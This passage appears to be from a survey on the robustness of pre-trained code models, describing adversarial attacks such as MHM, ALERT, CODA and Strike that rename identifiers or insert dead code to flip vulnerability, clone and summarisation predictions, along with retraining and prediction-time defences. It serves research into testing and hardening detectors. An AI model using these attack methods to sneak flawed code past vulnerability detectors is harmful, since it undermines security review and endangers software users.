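Larger models have not solved the problem either. In the same clone test, CodeSage, a contrastively trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 72.4 to 25.9. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) attacked code search engines by editing irrelevant programs so that they ranked above the right answer. Replacing 10% of the irrelevant candidates with edited versions cut the mean reciprocal rank of three strong embedding models from between 74% and 87% to below 10%, even though the attack used a different model to find its edits. Giving equivalent programs similar representations does not by itself prevent this, because the attack makes different programs look alike.

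Models that write code need a different training goal. If someone renames a variable in the input, the completion should use the new name, so penalising any change in output would discourage correct behaviour. He et al. propose training these models to change their output to match the edit, but leave this to future work.

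## Search attacks on CodeBERT and its relatives, from MHM to Strike

Most attacks on CodeBERT and similar pre-trained models are black-box and use the model's confidence in its answer to decide what to try next. Researchers published a series of such attacks between 2020 and 2026, usually justifying each new one by a weakness in earlier ones. Reported success rates rose sharply, but some claimed advantages disappeared when another group repeated the comparison.

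### Random names and natural names

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, picks a variable at random, proposes a new name from a large fixed list, and uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method, to decide whether to keep it. The attack keeps any name that lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. It keeps a name that raises the confidence with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one. If the score is one minus the confidence, for instance, a name that raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the score from 0.10 to 0.05, so the attack keeps it half the time. Accepting some of these worse names helps keep the search from getting stuck.

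Random proposals use many queries. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* reports that in its tests MHM needed an average of 457 model calls to find an adversarial example, while CARROT needed 192. But CARROT also uses gradients to choose its edits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, objected that MHM's replacement names are unnatural. In one of their examples, MHM takes a short function that checks whether a buffer is empty and renames `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The function still works, but a reviewer would probably reject it. Their attack, ALERT, hides each occurrence of a variable and has the pre-trained model predict what belongs there. It takes 60 suggestions per occurrence and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to that of the original name. In the buffer example, it suggests `queue`.

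ALERT also decides which variable to rename first. Let $p_y(x)$ be the model's confidence in the correct answer, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the program with the token at position $i$ hidden. The importance of variable $v$ is

$$I(v)=\sum_{i\in \text{pos}(v)}\big[p_y(x)-p_y(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

where $\text{pos}(v)$ lists the places where $v$ occurs. A name that matters little at any one place can still rank high if it occurs often. Starting with the most important variable, ALERT tries all its substitutes, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and moves on to the next variable.

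This greedy search can miss combinations of names that work only together. If the search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which splices lists of renamings together or changes single entries at random.

Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked in 100 functions. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 out of 5 and MHM's about 2. For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same natural names as ALERT. In vulnerability detection, MHM then changed 35.7% of CodeBERT's correct answers and ALERT changed 53.6%. For GraphCodeBERT, the rates were 55.2% and 77.0%. ALERT needed about half as many queries as MHM. Most of the gain came from ALERT's greedy stage. Its genetic algorithm added only 5 to 7 points on average and nearly tripled the number of queries.

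The comparison shows that ALERT searches better than MHM when both use the same names. It did not include MHM with its full list of names, so it does not establish that ALERT is the stronger attack overall.

Requiring natural names leaves the attacker far fewer renamings to try. With 30 substitutes per name, there are $31^5$, or about 29 million, ways to rename the five variables and parameters of `range`, compared with about $10^{20}$ if each could take any of 10,000 names. A model that withstands ALERT has therefore faced only a small part of the possible renamings, and none as odd as `ttypes`, the name that fooled code2vec. The restriction makes sense if a person will review the code, but if nobody reads what a detector passes, the attacker has no reason to choose natural names, and a test limited to them will overstate robustness.

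### Edits borrowed from programs of another class

Tian, Chen and Jin argued in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) that ALERT and CARROT search too large a space too greedily, so they get stuck and waste queries. Their attack, CODA, narrows the space by copying features from programs that the model puts in a different class.

In the CODA paper's example, CodeBERT correctly classifies a function as a sorting routine with 96.5% confidence. CODA compares it with a function that checks for palindromes, which uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. After CODA turns the sorting routine's `for` loops into `while` loops and renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, CodeBERT classifies it as a palindrome check with 90.9% confidence. The ALERT and CARROT attacks both failed on this function.

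CODA works in three steps:

1. It finds the class that the model considers second most likely and samples 256 correctly classified training programs from it. It hides all identifiers and keeps the 64 programs most similar to the target.
2. It applies 20 rules for rewriting loops, branches, arithmetic and constants, and chooses each rewrite with a probability that matches the 64 reference programs. If they contain 90 `while` loops and 30 `for` loops, each `for` loop in the target becomes a `while` loop with probability 0.75. It generates 64 rewritten versions and keeps the one closest to the reference programs.
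3. It renames identifiers using names from the reference programs, starting with the pairs closest in meaning, and checks the model's answer after each change.

CODA needs few queries because it does not use the model's confidence to steer the search. But it needs labelled programs, and Tian and colleagues took them from the target model's training set, which a real attacker may not have.

Averaged over five tasks, CODA changed 73.0% of CodeBERT's correct answers, CARROT 42.9% and ALERT 38.5%. In vulnerability detection, CODA changed 89.6%. Tian and colleagues report averages over ten runs, but their ALERT rates on the three tasks from the original ALERT paper match that paper's to two decimal places, so they probably took those rates from it.

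CODA still depends mostly on renaming, which works well only when the names come from well-chosen reference programs. Removing the structural rewrites lowered its average success rate on CodeBERT from 73.0% to 62.7%, while removing renaming lowered it to 35.1%. The rate was 30.8% with randomly chosen reference programs and 28.1% with only one reference program.

### A common comparison and cheaper search

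*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared MHM, ALERT, two other renaming attacks and a collection of random style edits on three models and three tasks. It limited the renaming attacks to 30 candidate names. No attack did well on success rate, efficiency and naturalness together. The attack with the highest success rate usually made the most queries. Names predicted from the surrounding code looked the most natural, and random names looked the least natural.

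These attacks had different search limits. MHM stopped after 100 rounds and the style edits after 500 candidates, while ALERT's limit grew with the number of identifiers. Part of the difference in success rates may therefore come from how long each attack was allowed to search.

Du and colleagues also found that renaming works best on identifiers inside `for` and `if` statements. Their attack, BeamAttack, groups identifiers by the kind of statement they occur in and tries the most promising groups first. It uses beam search, which keeps several versions of the program at each step instead of only the best one, as ALERT's greedy stage does. A name that looks second best at first can therefore still be chosen later. They report higher success rates than ALERT with fewer queries on six datasets.

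Huang, Sun and Yan's ITGen (2025) tries to use queries more efficiently. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe it as a form of Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past query results, predicts how well untried combinations of names would work and how uncertain each prediction is, and queries the most promising ones next. ITGen's statistical model can learn that some identifiers matter more than others, and its sampling method favours candidates that differ from each other. ITGen changes only identifiers.

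### Strike and edits written for each program

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues presented Strike. They argue that attacks limited to renaming produce adversarial programs that are too similar. They also argue that CODA's edits may not suit the program under attack, and that CODA can't be used against models that write summaries because it depends on class labels. Strike instead has a language model write edits for each program.

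*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that used part of this idea. The attack looks for syntax patterns that separate the target model's classes, uses a language model to fill in the missing details, and inserts the result as dead code. In authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for ALERT. Unlike Strike, it needs to collect patterns in advance.

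Strike first splits the program into small blocks. It prompts OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to insert one to four lines that have no effect into a block, and the language model returns ten versions. Strike discards those that do not parse, keeps the five most similar to the original block, and combines edits from different blocks, using the target model's confidence as a guide. It then repeats the process with instructions to rewrite a loop or condition in an equivalent form, and again with instructions to reorder independent statements.

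If the model's prediction has still not changed, Strike renames identifiers. It samples 256 programs from a public collection and keeps the 32 least similar to the target, whereas CODA keeps the most similar programs from another class. For each identifier, Strike takes the 30 closest names from those 32 programs and substitutes them greedily, allowing up to two consecutive substitutions that do not help.

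Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on three tasks. The test sets held 4,000 pairs from BigCloneBench, 2,732 C functions for vulnerability detection, and 10,955 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented code, for summarisation. The table gives each attack's success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over the three models. A dash means they could not run the attack on that task.

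| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.5 | 98.5 | 73.5 |
| CODA | 24.6 | 93.3 | – |
| ITGen | 20.7 | – | – |
| ALERT | 17.9 | 63.1 | 48.4 |
| BeamAttack | 14.2 | – | 37.3 |

Strike had the highest success rate on every model and task. The summarisation figures are harder to interpret, because an attack counts as successful when the BLEU score falls to zero, which usually means that the new summary shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A correct summary in different words can also score zero, and the models averaged only 19 to 20 out of 100 before the attacks.

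In the later comparison, BeamAttack did worse than ALERT on both tasks where the two were tested, although Du and colleagues had found the opposite. Tian and colleagues reported that CODA needed fewer queries than ALERT on every task, but in the later comparison CODA used the most queries in vulnerability detection and ALERT the fewest. The later tests used partly different models and data, and adapting someone else's attack to a new dataset can weaken it. But designers also tend to know their own attack better than the ones they compare it with, so a lead reported in an attack's own paper is weak evidence until another group confirms it.

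Strike needed many queries to succeed in vulnerability detection, averaging 1,505 per function for CodeBERT, 1,409 for CodeGPT and 698 for CodeT5. Summarisation took far fewer, 155 for CodeBERT and 241 for CodeGPT. The language model added about four to five requests per program. A service that limits queries or hides its confidence scores would make such a search difficult. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, the attack on CodeGPT's vulnerability detector needed only 332 queries, but its success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

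The language model's edits, the new part of the method, contribute less than renaming does. Removing them lowered the average ASR over the three tasks by 13 to 16 points, depending on the model, while removing renaming lowered it by 27 to 48 points. Attackers have added many kinds of edit in the six years since MHM, but these models remain most sensitive to names.

Twelve programmers rated 330 pairs of original and edited programs from one to five for naturalness and for similarity to the original. Strike's naturalness ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and its similarity ratings were comparable to those of ALERT and BeamAttack. The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.679, just above the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions. CODA got lower ratings on both questions, although the four raters in its own study had given it about 4.5,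 level with ALERT. Duan and colleagues suggest that CODA disrupts the code by inserting blocks from other programs. This explanation is doubtful, because Tian and colleagues describe CODA as copying names and coding habits, not transplanting blocks.

### What remains of 1,742 correct answers

Before the attack, CodeBERT labelled 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions correctly, a clean accuracy of 63.8%. Strike changed 98.88% of these answers, which leaves

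$$1{,}742\times(1-0.9888)\approx 20$$

correct answers and a robust accuracy of 20/2,732, or 0.7%. CodeBERT had got the other 990 functions wrong from the start.

The attack caused CodeBERT to misclassify 99.2% of the 905 flawed functions and 98.5% of the 837 safe functions that it had originally classified correctly. The edits therefore do not merely push every function towards one label.

Such a high success rate reflects a weak detector as well as a strong attack. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so CodeBERT was only about 14 points better than chance. Many of its correct answers probably relied on slight or accidental evidence that a few edits could outweigh. In clone detection, CodeBERT started at 96.3% accuracy, and the same attack succeeded on 42.0% of its correct answers, leaving a robust accuracy of about 56%. The tasks also differ in how much the attacker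 can change, since Strike edits only one of the two programs in a clone pair.

The detector's low clean accuracy also limits what a defence could achieve. Even if a defence preserved all 1,742 correct answers under attack, bringing the ASR to zero, the detector would still mislabel more than a third of the functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer code model with 1.5 billion parameters, has the same problem. Its clean accuracy was 61.9%, and Strike succeeded on 99.96% of its correct answers.

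### Running the edited programs

A language model told to preserve a program's behaviour may still change it, and if the edit removes the flaw, "safe" becomes the right answer. Duan and colleagues therefore checked every successful example against static rules, such as a ban on inserted lines that assign to existing variables. Dead code and renaming almost always passed, but rewritten control structures passed only 92.6% of the time, mostly because the checker could not confirm that they were equivalent to the originals.

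For vulnerability detection, they also compiled and ran the programs before and after each edit. They describe their data as the Juliet suite, a collection of small C test programs with known flaws. They put each edited function back into its original source file and changed nothing else. A flawed program had to fail in the same way after the edit, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output.

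About 88% of the cases could be compiled, run and given a consistent verdict. Among these, 98.4% to 98.8% of the edited programs kept their original behaviour. Counting only attacks that preserved behaviour, the confirmed ASR was 97.57% for CodeBERT, 97.62% for CodeGPT and 96.35% for CodeT5. For CodeBERT, that is about 1,501 successes in 1,538 cases. Even if every attack on the 204 unchecked functions had been invalid, Strike would have succeeded on 86% of all 1,742. Running both versions of a program on its test inputs does not prove that they always behave alike, but invalid edits are unlikely to explain much of the success rate.

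It is less clear which functions these figures describe. The dataset has 21,854 training functions and 2,732 each for validation and testing, and CodeBERT's accuracy on it is 63.76%. Yang and colleagues report the same four numbers for Devign, whose functions come from QEMU and FFmpeg. Duan and colleagues do not explain the match. Devign's isolated functions would be hard to run in this way, so they may have misdescribed either the data or the split. Until they explain the match, the execution check is weaker support for the main result than it appears.

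### Retraining on one attack and testing on another

Each of these attacks can also supply training data. Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training programs, added the results to the training data and fine-tuned the models. The retrained CodeBERT detector correctly labelled 88.1% of the ALERT examples that had fooled the original.

Tian and colleagues then compared attacks as sources of training data. They split each test set in half, ran CARROT, ALERT and CODA on one half, and fine-tuned a separate model on each attack's results. They tested every model on the successful examples that all three attacks produced from the other half. On CODA's examples, average accuracy across 15 combinations of model and task was 49.7% for the models trained on CARROT, 58.1% for ALERT and 74.0% for CODA.

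The amount of training data appears to matter a great deal. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, a CodeBERT vulnerability detector trained on ALERT's examples corrected only 26.3% of other ALERT examples, compared with 88.1% in the ALERT paper by Yang and colleagues. The obvious difference is that Yang and colleagues drew their adversarial examples from 21,854 training functions, while Tian and colleagues used half of a test set of 2,732.

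Duan and colleagues repeated the split-test-set design with the newer attacks. If an attack failed on a program in the first half, they trained on the version that had lowered the model's score most. They kept only the successful adversarial examples from the second half, and these formed one fixed test set per attack. The table shows the percentage of Strike's examples that the retrained vulnerability detectors labelled correctly.

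| Fine-tuned on examples from | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 47.4 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| CODA | 58.1 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 55.4 |
| Strike | 64.9 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 68.6 |

Training on the older attacks left the detectors wrong on almost half of Strike's examples. Training on Strike reduced this to just under a third, with little change in clean accuracy. In clone detection, models trained on ITGen's and BeamAttack's examples were right on 77.7% and 75.1% of Strike's, while the Strike-trained CodeGPT and CodeT5 reached 90% and 92%. The gains were small for summarisation, where CodeGPT scored 9.9 BLEU on Strike's examples after training on Strike, compared with 9.5 after training on ALERT or BeamAttack.

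An accuracy of 50.8% on Strike's examples is about what a coin toss would achieve, though it looks like a large improvement because the original detectors were wrong on all of them by construction. The search also stops as soon as the detector's answer changes, so many of these programs probably lie only just on the wrong side of the original model's decision boundary. Almost any retraining moves that boundary and may correct some of them by accident. Measuring this effect requires a control model fine-tuned for equally long on unedited code, and Duan and colleagues report none.

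The comparison also gives little evidence of how models handle unfamiliar kinds of edit. Strike's inserted lines were new to ALERT-trained models, but Strike also renames identifiers, so its examples mix familiar edits with new ones. Risse and Böhme separated the two by training vulnerability detectors on one transformation and testing them on another.

As with any fixed adversarial test set, the results also leave open how the retrained models would fare against a new search. Suppose an attacker now runs Strike on the Strike-trained detectors, and let $s$ be the share of the corrected functions on which this new search succeeds. Robust accuracy on the functions in the fixed set is then at most

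$$0.686\times(1-s)$$

This is 68.6% if the new search never succeeds and 6.9% if it succeeds on 90% of them. The results in the table are compatible with either figure. The fixed set also omits functions on which the original search failed, so it does not measure whether retraining made any of those easier to attack. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures performance on these fixed subsets rather than robustness over the whole test distribution.

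The missing test would have taken little computation. Half of the test set contains about 870 functions that CodeBERT labels correctly. At 1,505 queries each, a new search would need about 1.3 million model calls, or 22 minutes at 1,000 programs per second, plus about 3,200 requests to the language model. ALERT, MHM and CODA have since been used to test a defence that takes a vote among several versions of the input. Those results also depend on whether the attacker searches against the complete defended system.

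## Vulnerability detectors trained on one transformation and tested on another

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024) trained vulnerability detectors on one transformation and tested them on every other. They point out that earlier defenders had mostly tested on edits similar to those in training. Henkel and colleagues trained on names chosen with gradients and tested on random ones, and Yang and colleagues trained on ALERT's names and tested on MHM's. Duan and colleagues later compared training on different attacks, but all of those attacks rename identifiers.

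### The cross-transformation algorithm

Let $S(A,B)$ be the score of a detector trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$. $Tr$ and $Te$ are the original training and test sets, and $Tr_k$ and $Te_k$ are the same sets after transformation $k$ has changed every function. For $N$ transformations, the algorithm computes three average effects, all measured against the ordinary score $S(Tr,Te)$:

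$$E_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(Tr,Te_k)-S(Tr,Te)\big]$$

$$E_{\text{same}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(Tr_k,Te_k)-S(Tr,Te)\big]$$

$$E_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\ne k}\big[S(Tr_k,Te_j)-S(Tr,Te)\big]$$

The first average is the loss when only the test code is transformed. The second is the loss that remains when the training code has the same transformation, and the third is the loss when the training code has a different one. All three averages give each test transformation equal weight, so differences between them cannot come from one average using easier test transformations.

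An invented detector shows how to read the results:

| Training code | Test code | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 64 | – |
| Original | Transformed | 60 | −4 |
| Same transformation as the test | Transformed | 63 | −1 |
| Different transformation | Transformed | 58 | −6 |

The ordinary detector loses 4 points when the code is edited. Training on the same transformation used in the test recovers 3 of those points, or 75% of the loss. Training on a different transformation increases the loss by 2 points, or 50%. Someone who tested only on the transformation used in training would conclude that the defence had nearly solved the problem.

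### Results for six detectors

Risse and Böhme took five of the best open-source detectors on the CodeXGLUE leaderboard (UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBART and CodeBERT) and added GraphCodeBERT. All six are transformers pre-trained on code. Risse and Böhme fine-tuned and tested each detector on two datasets. They measured accuracy on Devign and F1 on VulDeePecker, which contains C and C++ samples with mainly buffer and resource-management errors. Each detector needed 12 training runs per dataset, for a total of 144 runs across all six detectors and both datasets.

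Of the 11 transformations, two rename the function or its parameters and one reorders the parameters. Four add or remove comments or white space. The others insert code that never runs, add a call to an extra function, move the body into a separate function, or apply one of the first ten at random. The table gives the change in score in points.

| Detector | Devign, ordinary training | Devign, same edit | Devign, different edit | VulDeePecker, ordinary training | VulDeePecker, same edit | VulDeePecker, different edit |
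|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| CoTexT | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| CodeBERT | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −0.7 | −8.2 |
| VulBERTa | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| PLBART | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |

Training on the same transformation used in testing restored, on average, 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. Training on a different transformation increased those losses by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

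The last two percentages make the losses sound larger than they are. They appear to average each detector's own percentage, which gives great weight to detectors whose losses were small to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better on that dataset after mismatched training. When the average losses are compared directly, the further loss on VulDeePecker is about a third. On Devign it is 0.7 points, or about 19 of the 2,732 test functions.

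The further loss may also arise because the algorithm, as printed, replaces the original functions in the training data with transformed ones, whereas defenders usually keep both. Yefet and colleagues had found that fine-tuning code2vec on adversarial programs alone lowered F1 far more than training on a mixture. An appendix by Risse and Böhme also supports this explanation. Relative to their own accuracy on unedited code, the mismatched detectors lost a very similar amount of accuracy to ordinary detectors. They may therefore have started from a lower accuracy without being any more sensitive to new edits. The evidence that training on one edit gives no protection against others is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

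### Small losses in accuracy can hide many changed answers

The most damaging edits on Devign were reordering the parameters, adding a call to an extra function, and pasting code from the training set into a comment. Adding the extra function lowered scores by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector. Random renaming lowered them by about a point or less. ALERT searches for the most damaging names, but Risse and Böhme did not, so the losses they measured give little indication of what an attacker could achieve.

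Accuracy also records only the net effect of an edit. If an edit spoils 300 correct answers and corrects 280 wrong ones, the number of correct answers falls by only 20. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, counted the changed answers for VulBERTa and PLBART on Devign. Their edits changed 49% of the predictions, 25% from vulnerable to safe and 24% from safe to vulnerable. They used a different list of edits, so the figure does not apply exactly here, but it suggests that a detector can lose little accuracy while changing many of its answers.

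Hort and colleagues also checked whether published transformations do what their designers claim. They took 39 transformations from four public code repositories, including those of Risse and Böhme, RoPGen, and Quiring and colleagues, and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed the program's behaviour in at least one case. Such an error matters when testing a vulnerability detector only if it adds or removes a flaw, but some of the measured losses may come from these faulty edits.

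The size of the losses also depends heavily on the choice of transformations. Removing comments and extra white space before classification would defeat four of the 11, and none of the 11 rewrites a loop or a condition. UniXcoder, which lost the most accuracy on Devign, lost only 0.1% on average when *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested it on four such rewrites. Risse and Böhme reply that their transformations are only a tool for exposing overfitting and that others can substitute harder ones. This is a fair reply for their comparison of matched and mismatched training.

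### Telling a flaw from its patch

Their second algorithm tests edits that should change the answer. Recall that `range` reads `values[0]` even when the list is empty. Here are two lines that a programmer could add at the top of the function:

```c
/* Dead code: the flaw remains */
if (0) { return 0; }

/* Patch: an empty list no longer reaches values[0] */
if (n <= 0) { return 0; }
```

A good detector should flag the function after the first edit, which only adds dead code, and pass it after the second, which patches the vulnerability, although the two added lines look almost the same. A detector that flags every function is perfectly robust to dead code but wrongly flags every patched function. Training a detector to ignore inserted `if` statements could make it more likely to overlook a patch. Risse and Böhme did not run the patch test on detectors trained on transformed code, so their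 results don't show whether this happens.

For this test, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a set of about 26,200 C functions. Half are the functions that Devign labels vulnerable, and half are the patched versions, which they recovered from the histories of QEMU and FFmpeg. They trained the six detectors on each dataset and tested them on both. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
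|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7 | 43.4 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9 | 59.8 |

A coin toss would score 50% on the pairs, and so would a detector that always gave both versions the same answer. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the detector gets both versions right, and $r$ the share in which it passes the flawed version and flags the patched one. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-r}{2}$$

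CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so $r$ was 41 percentage points larger than $a$. On at least 41% of the pairs, it therefore labelled the patched version vulnerable and the vulnerable version safe. Risse and Böhme do not explain this. One possible reason is that patches usually add code and the detector associates longer functions with vulnerabilities.

Training detectors on the pairs raised their accuracy on such pairs to only 59.8%, and the detectors did poorly on ordinary Devign functions. *PatchCon* (2026) therefore uses patches in contrastive learning, treating a flawed function and its patched version as a negative pair and giving such pairs extra emphasis. Methods such as ClawSAT use unrelated programs as negatives instead.

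### Label errors and missing context

Some of the labels behind these scores are wrong. Risse and Böhme inspected 100 Devign functions labelled vulnerable, found a real flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If the original function has no flaw, its "patched" version probably has none either, and a perfect detector would call both safe and be marked wrong on the original. At these error rates, a perfect detector would score between 84% and 89% on VulnPatchPairs. Such label errors move scores towards 50%, so they cannot explain an average of 43.4%. They are also unlikely to explain the difference between matched and mismatched training, because both use the same labels.

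A deeper objection is that a function on its own often does not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. `range` is dangerous only if some caller can pass it an empty list. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that in nine in ten papers from the previous five years, the detector judges a single function without its surroundings. When two security researchers independently labelled 300 functions as vulnerable or not for that study, they agreed on 82%. Because of this missing context, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) abandons yes-or-no scores and reports potential flaws that may or may not be real, depending on the calling code.

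Missing context weakens the patch test less than it weakens ordinary benchmarks, because both versions of a function usually have the same callers and a reviewer can often tell which version is safer without seeing them. But VulnPatchPairs scores each version separately, so a detector that flags both for lack of context gets no credit for ranking the flawed one as more dangerous.

### Larger models

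The six detectors are small by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets. Both datasets contain the same flawed C and C++ functions, but one pairs them with their patched versions and the other with unrelated safe functions.

Models trained on the unrelated functions wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of unrelated safe code in testing, but 94% to 95% of patched code. They had learned what kind of function tends to have flaws, and patched functions are still of that kind. Training on patches helped little, as accuracy on the paired test set was then 56% to 58% and flagging everything would have scored about 56%. The results are not directly comparable with those on VulnPatchPairs because the datasets differ, but they give no sign that larger models have overcome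 the problem. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) shows that F1, a common metric, can hide the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B judged both versions correctly in only 0.4% of pairs but had an F1 of 0.664, because it flagged both versions in almost all the others.

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on seven edits, including random names, unreachable code and extra line breaks. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. When they instead trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, most losses were at most 1.1 points. But on the paired data, these reasoning models were right only 52% to 54% of the time, less often than if they had flagged everything.

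Reasoning also reduced false alarms on patched functions, mainly because the models flagged fewer functions overall. After training on unrelated functions, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97.0% of flawed functions and 94.4% of patched ones. With reasoning, it flagged 69.4% and 64.6%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model separates flawed functions from patched ones, grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

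Tests on newer detectors give mixed results. *LLMxCPG* (2025) applied transformations drawn from Risse and Böhme to a detector that gives a language model selected parts of a program. Robustness varied between datasets, and F1 rose by 2.1% on one of them. *ConceptCoder* (2026) used a harder test, renaming variables and inserting dead calls with names that occurred only in the opposite class of the training data. Its additional training stage did not include those edits, but it improved on ordinary fine-tuning for every model tested. The clearest successes were its Llama-based models, though their F1 scores were still low, at somewhere above 30 out of 100.

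These studies edited the test code but not the training code. They show that larger detectors can still be sensitive to edits, but they do not repeat the comparison between matched and mismatched training, so they do not show whether its main result holds for larger detectors.

### Training on many transformations at once

A defender would normally train on several transformations together. Risse and Böhme tried this on Devign by applying a random transformation from the first ten, excluding the one used in the test, to each training function. Accuracy partly recovered, to a level higher than after training on a single different transformation but lower than after training on the test transformation itself. This qualifies their broader claim that the gains apply only to the specific transformations used in training.

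They had expected a partial recovery because their list contains groups of similar edits. If the test inserts one kind of comment, the training mixture still contains another. To test whether mixed training protects against a new kind of edit, researchers would have to leave out the whole group, for example by removing every transformation that touches comments from the training mixture and then testing on comments.

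Training on a mixture of edits also helps in code generation. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on several levels of edit were more robust to other levels than models fine-tuned on one, with only a small loss on unedited inputs. Training on some edits also gave better protection against other types than training on simpler edits did. The benefit may be smaller for vulnerability detectors, because they have to learn from labels that are often wrong, whereas generated programs can be run against tests.

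Even a long list of transformations can miss versions of a single kind of edit. *Auto-SPT* (2025) used automatically designed transformations to attack clone detectors. Its versions of four established edits worked better than the earlier ones. Adding more versions of these edits soon stopped helping, with little gain from 12 to 16, while a set of 20 newly designed transformations remained diverse throughout. A defender who trains on "dead code" therefore trains on particular ways of writing it, and an attacker can look for others.

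## Defences applied at prediction time: cleaning, normalising and voting

Retraining a code model on edited programs takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model through a public interface does not have. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han and colleagues report that hardening CodeBERT with RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other styles, took 39 hours for defect detection (their name for vulnerability detection) and 95 hours for clone detection. SPACE, which shifts the embeddings of identifiers during training, took 37 minutes and almost three hours for the same tasks. Anyone who later replaces the model has to repeat the training. Some defenders have therefore left the model unchanged and worked at prediction time, either by changing the program before it reaches the model or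 by combining the model's predictions on several versions of the program.

### Replacing suspicious names

Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, introduced CodeDenoise to correct the ordinary errors of a deployed model. In their example, CodeBERT mistakes a bubble sort for a selection sort, apparently because one variable has the name `a1_selection`. CodeDenoise renames it to `count`, and CodeBERT then gives the right answer. The method has three steps:

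1. **Detection.** It makes as many copies of the program as the program has identifiers, and renames one randomly chosen identifier in each. If the model's majority answer on the copies differs from its answer on the original, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as suspect.
2. **Localisation.** It ranks the identifiers by their attention weights, numbers inside the network that indicate how much each token contributes to the prediction.
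3. **Cleaning.** Starting from the top of the ranking, it hides a name and has a separate CodeBERT predict a replacement. It fine-tunes this second CodeBERT only on programs that the target model classifies correctly. As soon as a replacement changes the target model's answer, CodeDenoise stops and returns the new answer.

Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, CodeDenoise corrected 21.9% of the errors and spoiled 0.09% of the correct answers, taking about half a second per program. On a defect-prediction task, it spoiled 0.28% of the correct answers with its detection step and 13.3% without it. The step matters because CodeDenoise renames identifiers until the answer changes, which is what an attacker does to a correctly classified program.

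In a small test, Tian and colleagues ran CodeDenoise on adversarial examples from ALERT, the attack that picks natural-looking names. It flagged 90.6% of them and corrected the model's answer for 56.2% of those, about half of the total. The detection rate is probably high because ALERT's examples tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where one more renaming can flip the answer back. An attacker who knew about CodeDenoise could keep renaming after the first wrong answer until most single renamings no longer changed it, and the detection step would then treat the program as normal. CodeDenoise also reads the model's attention weights, so it cannot protect a model when only its outputs are available.

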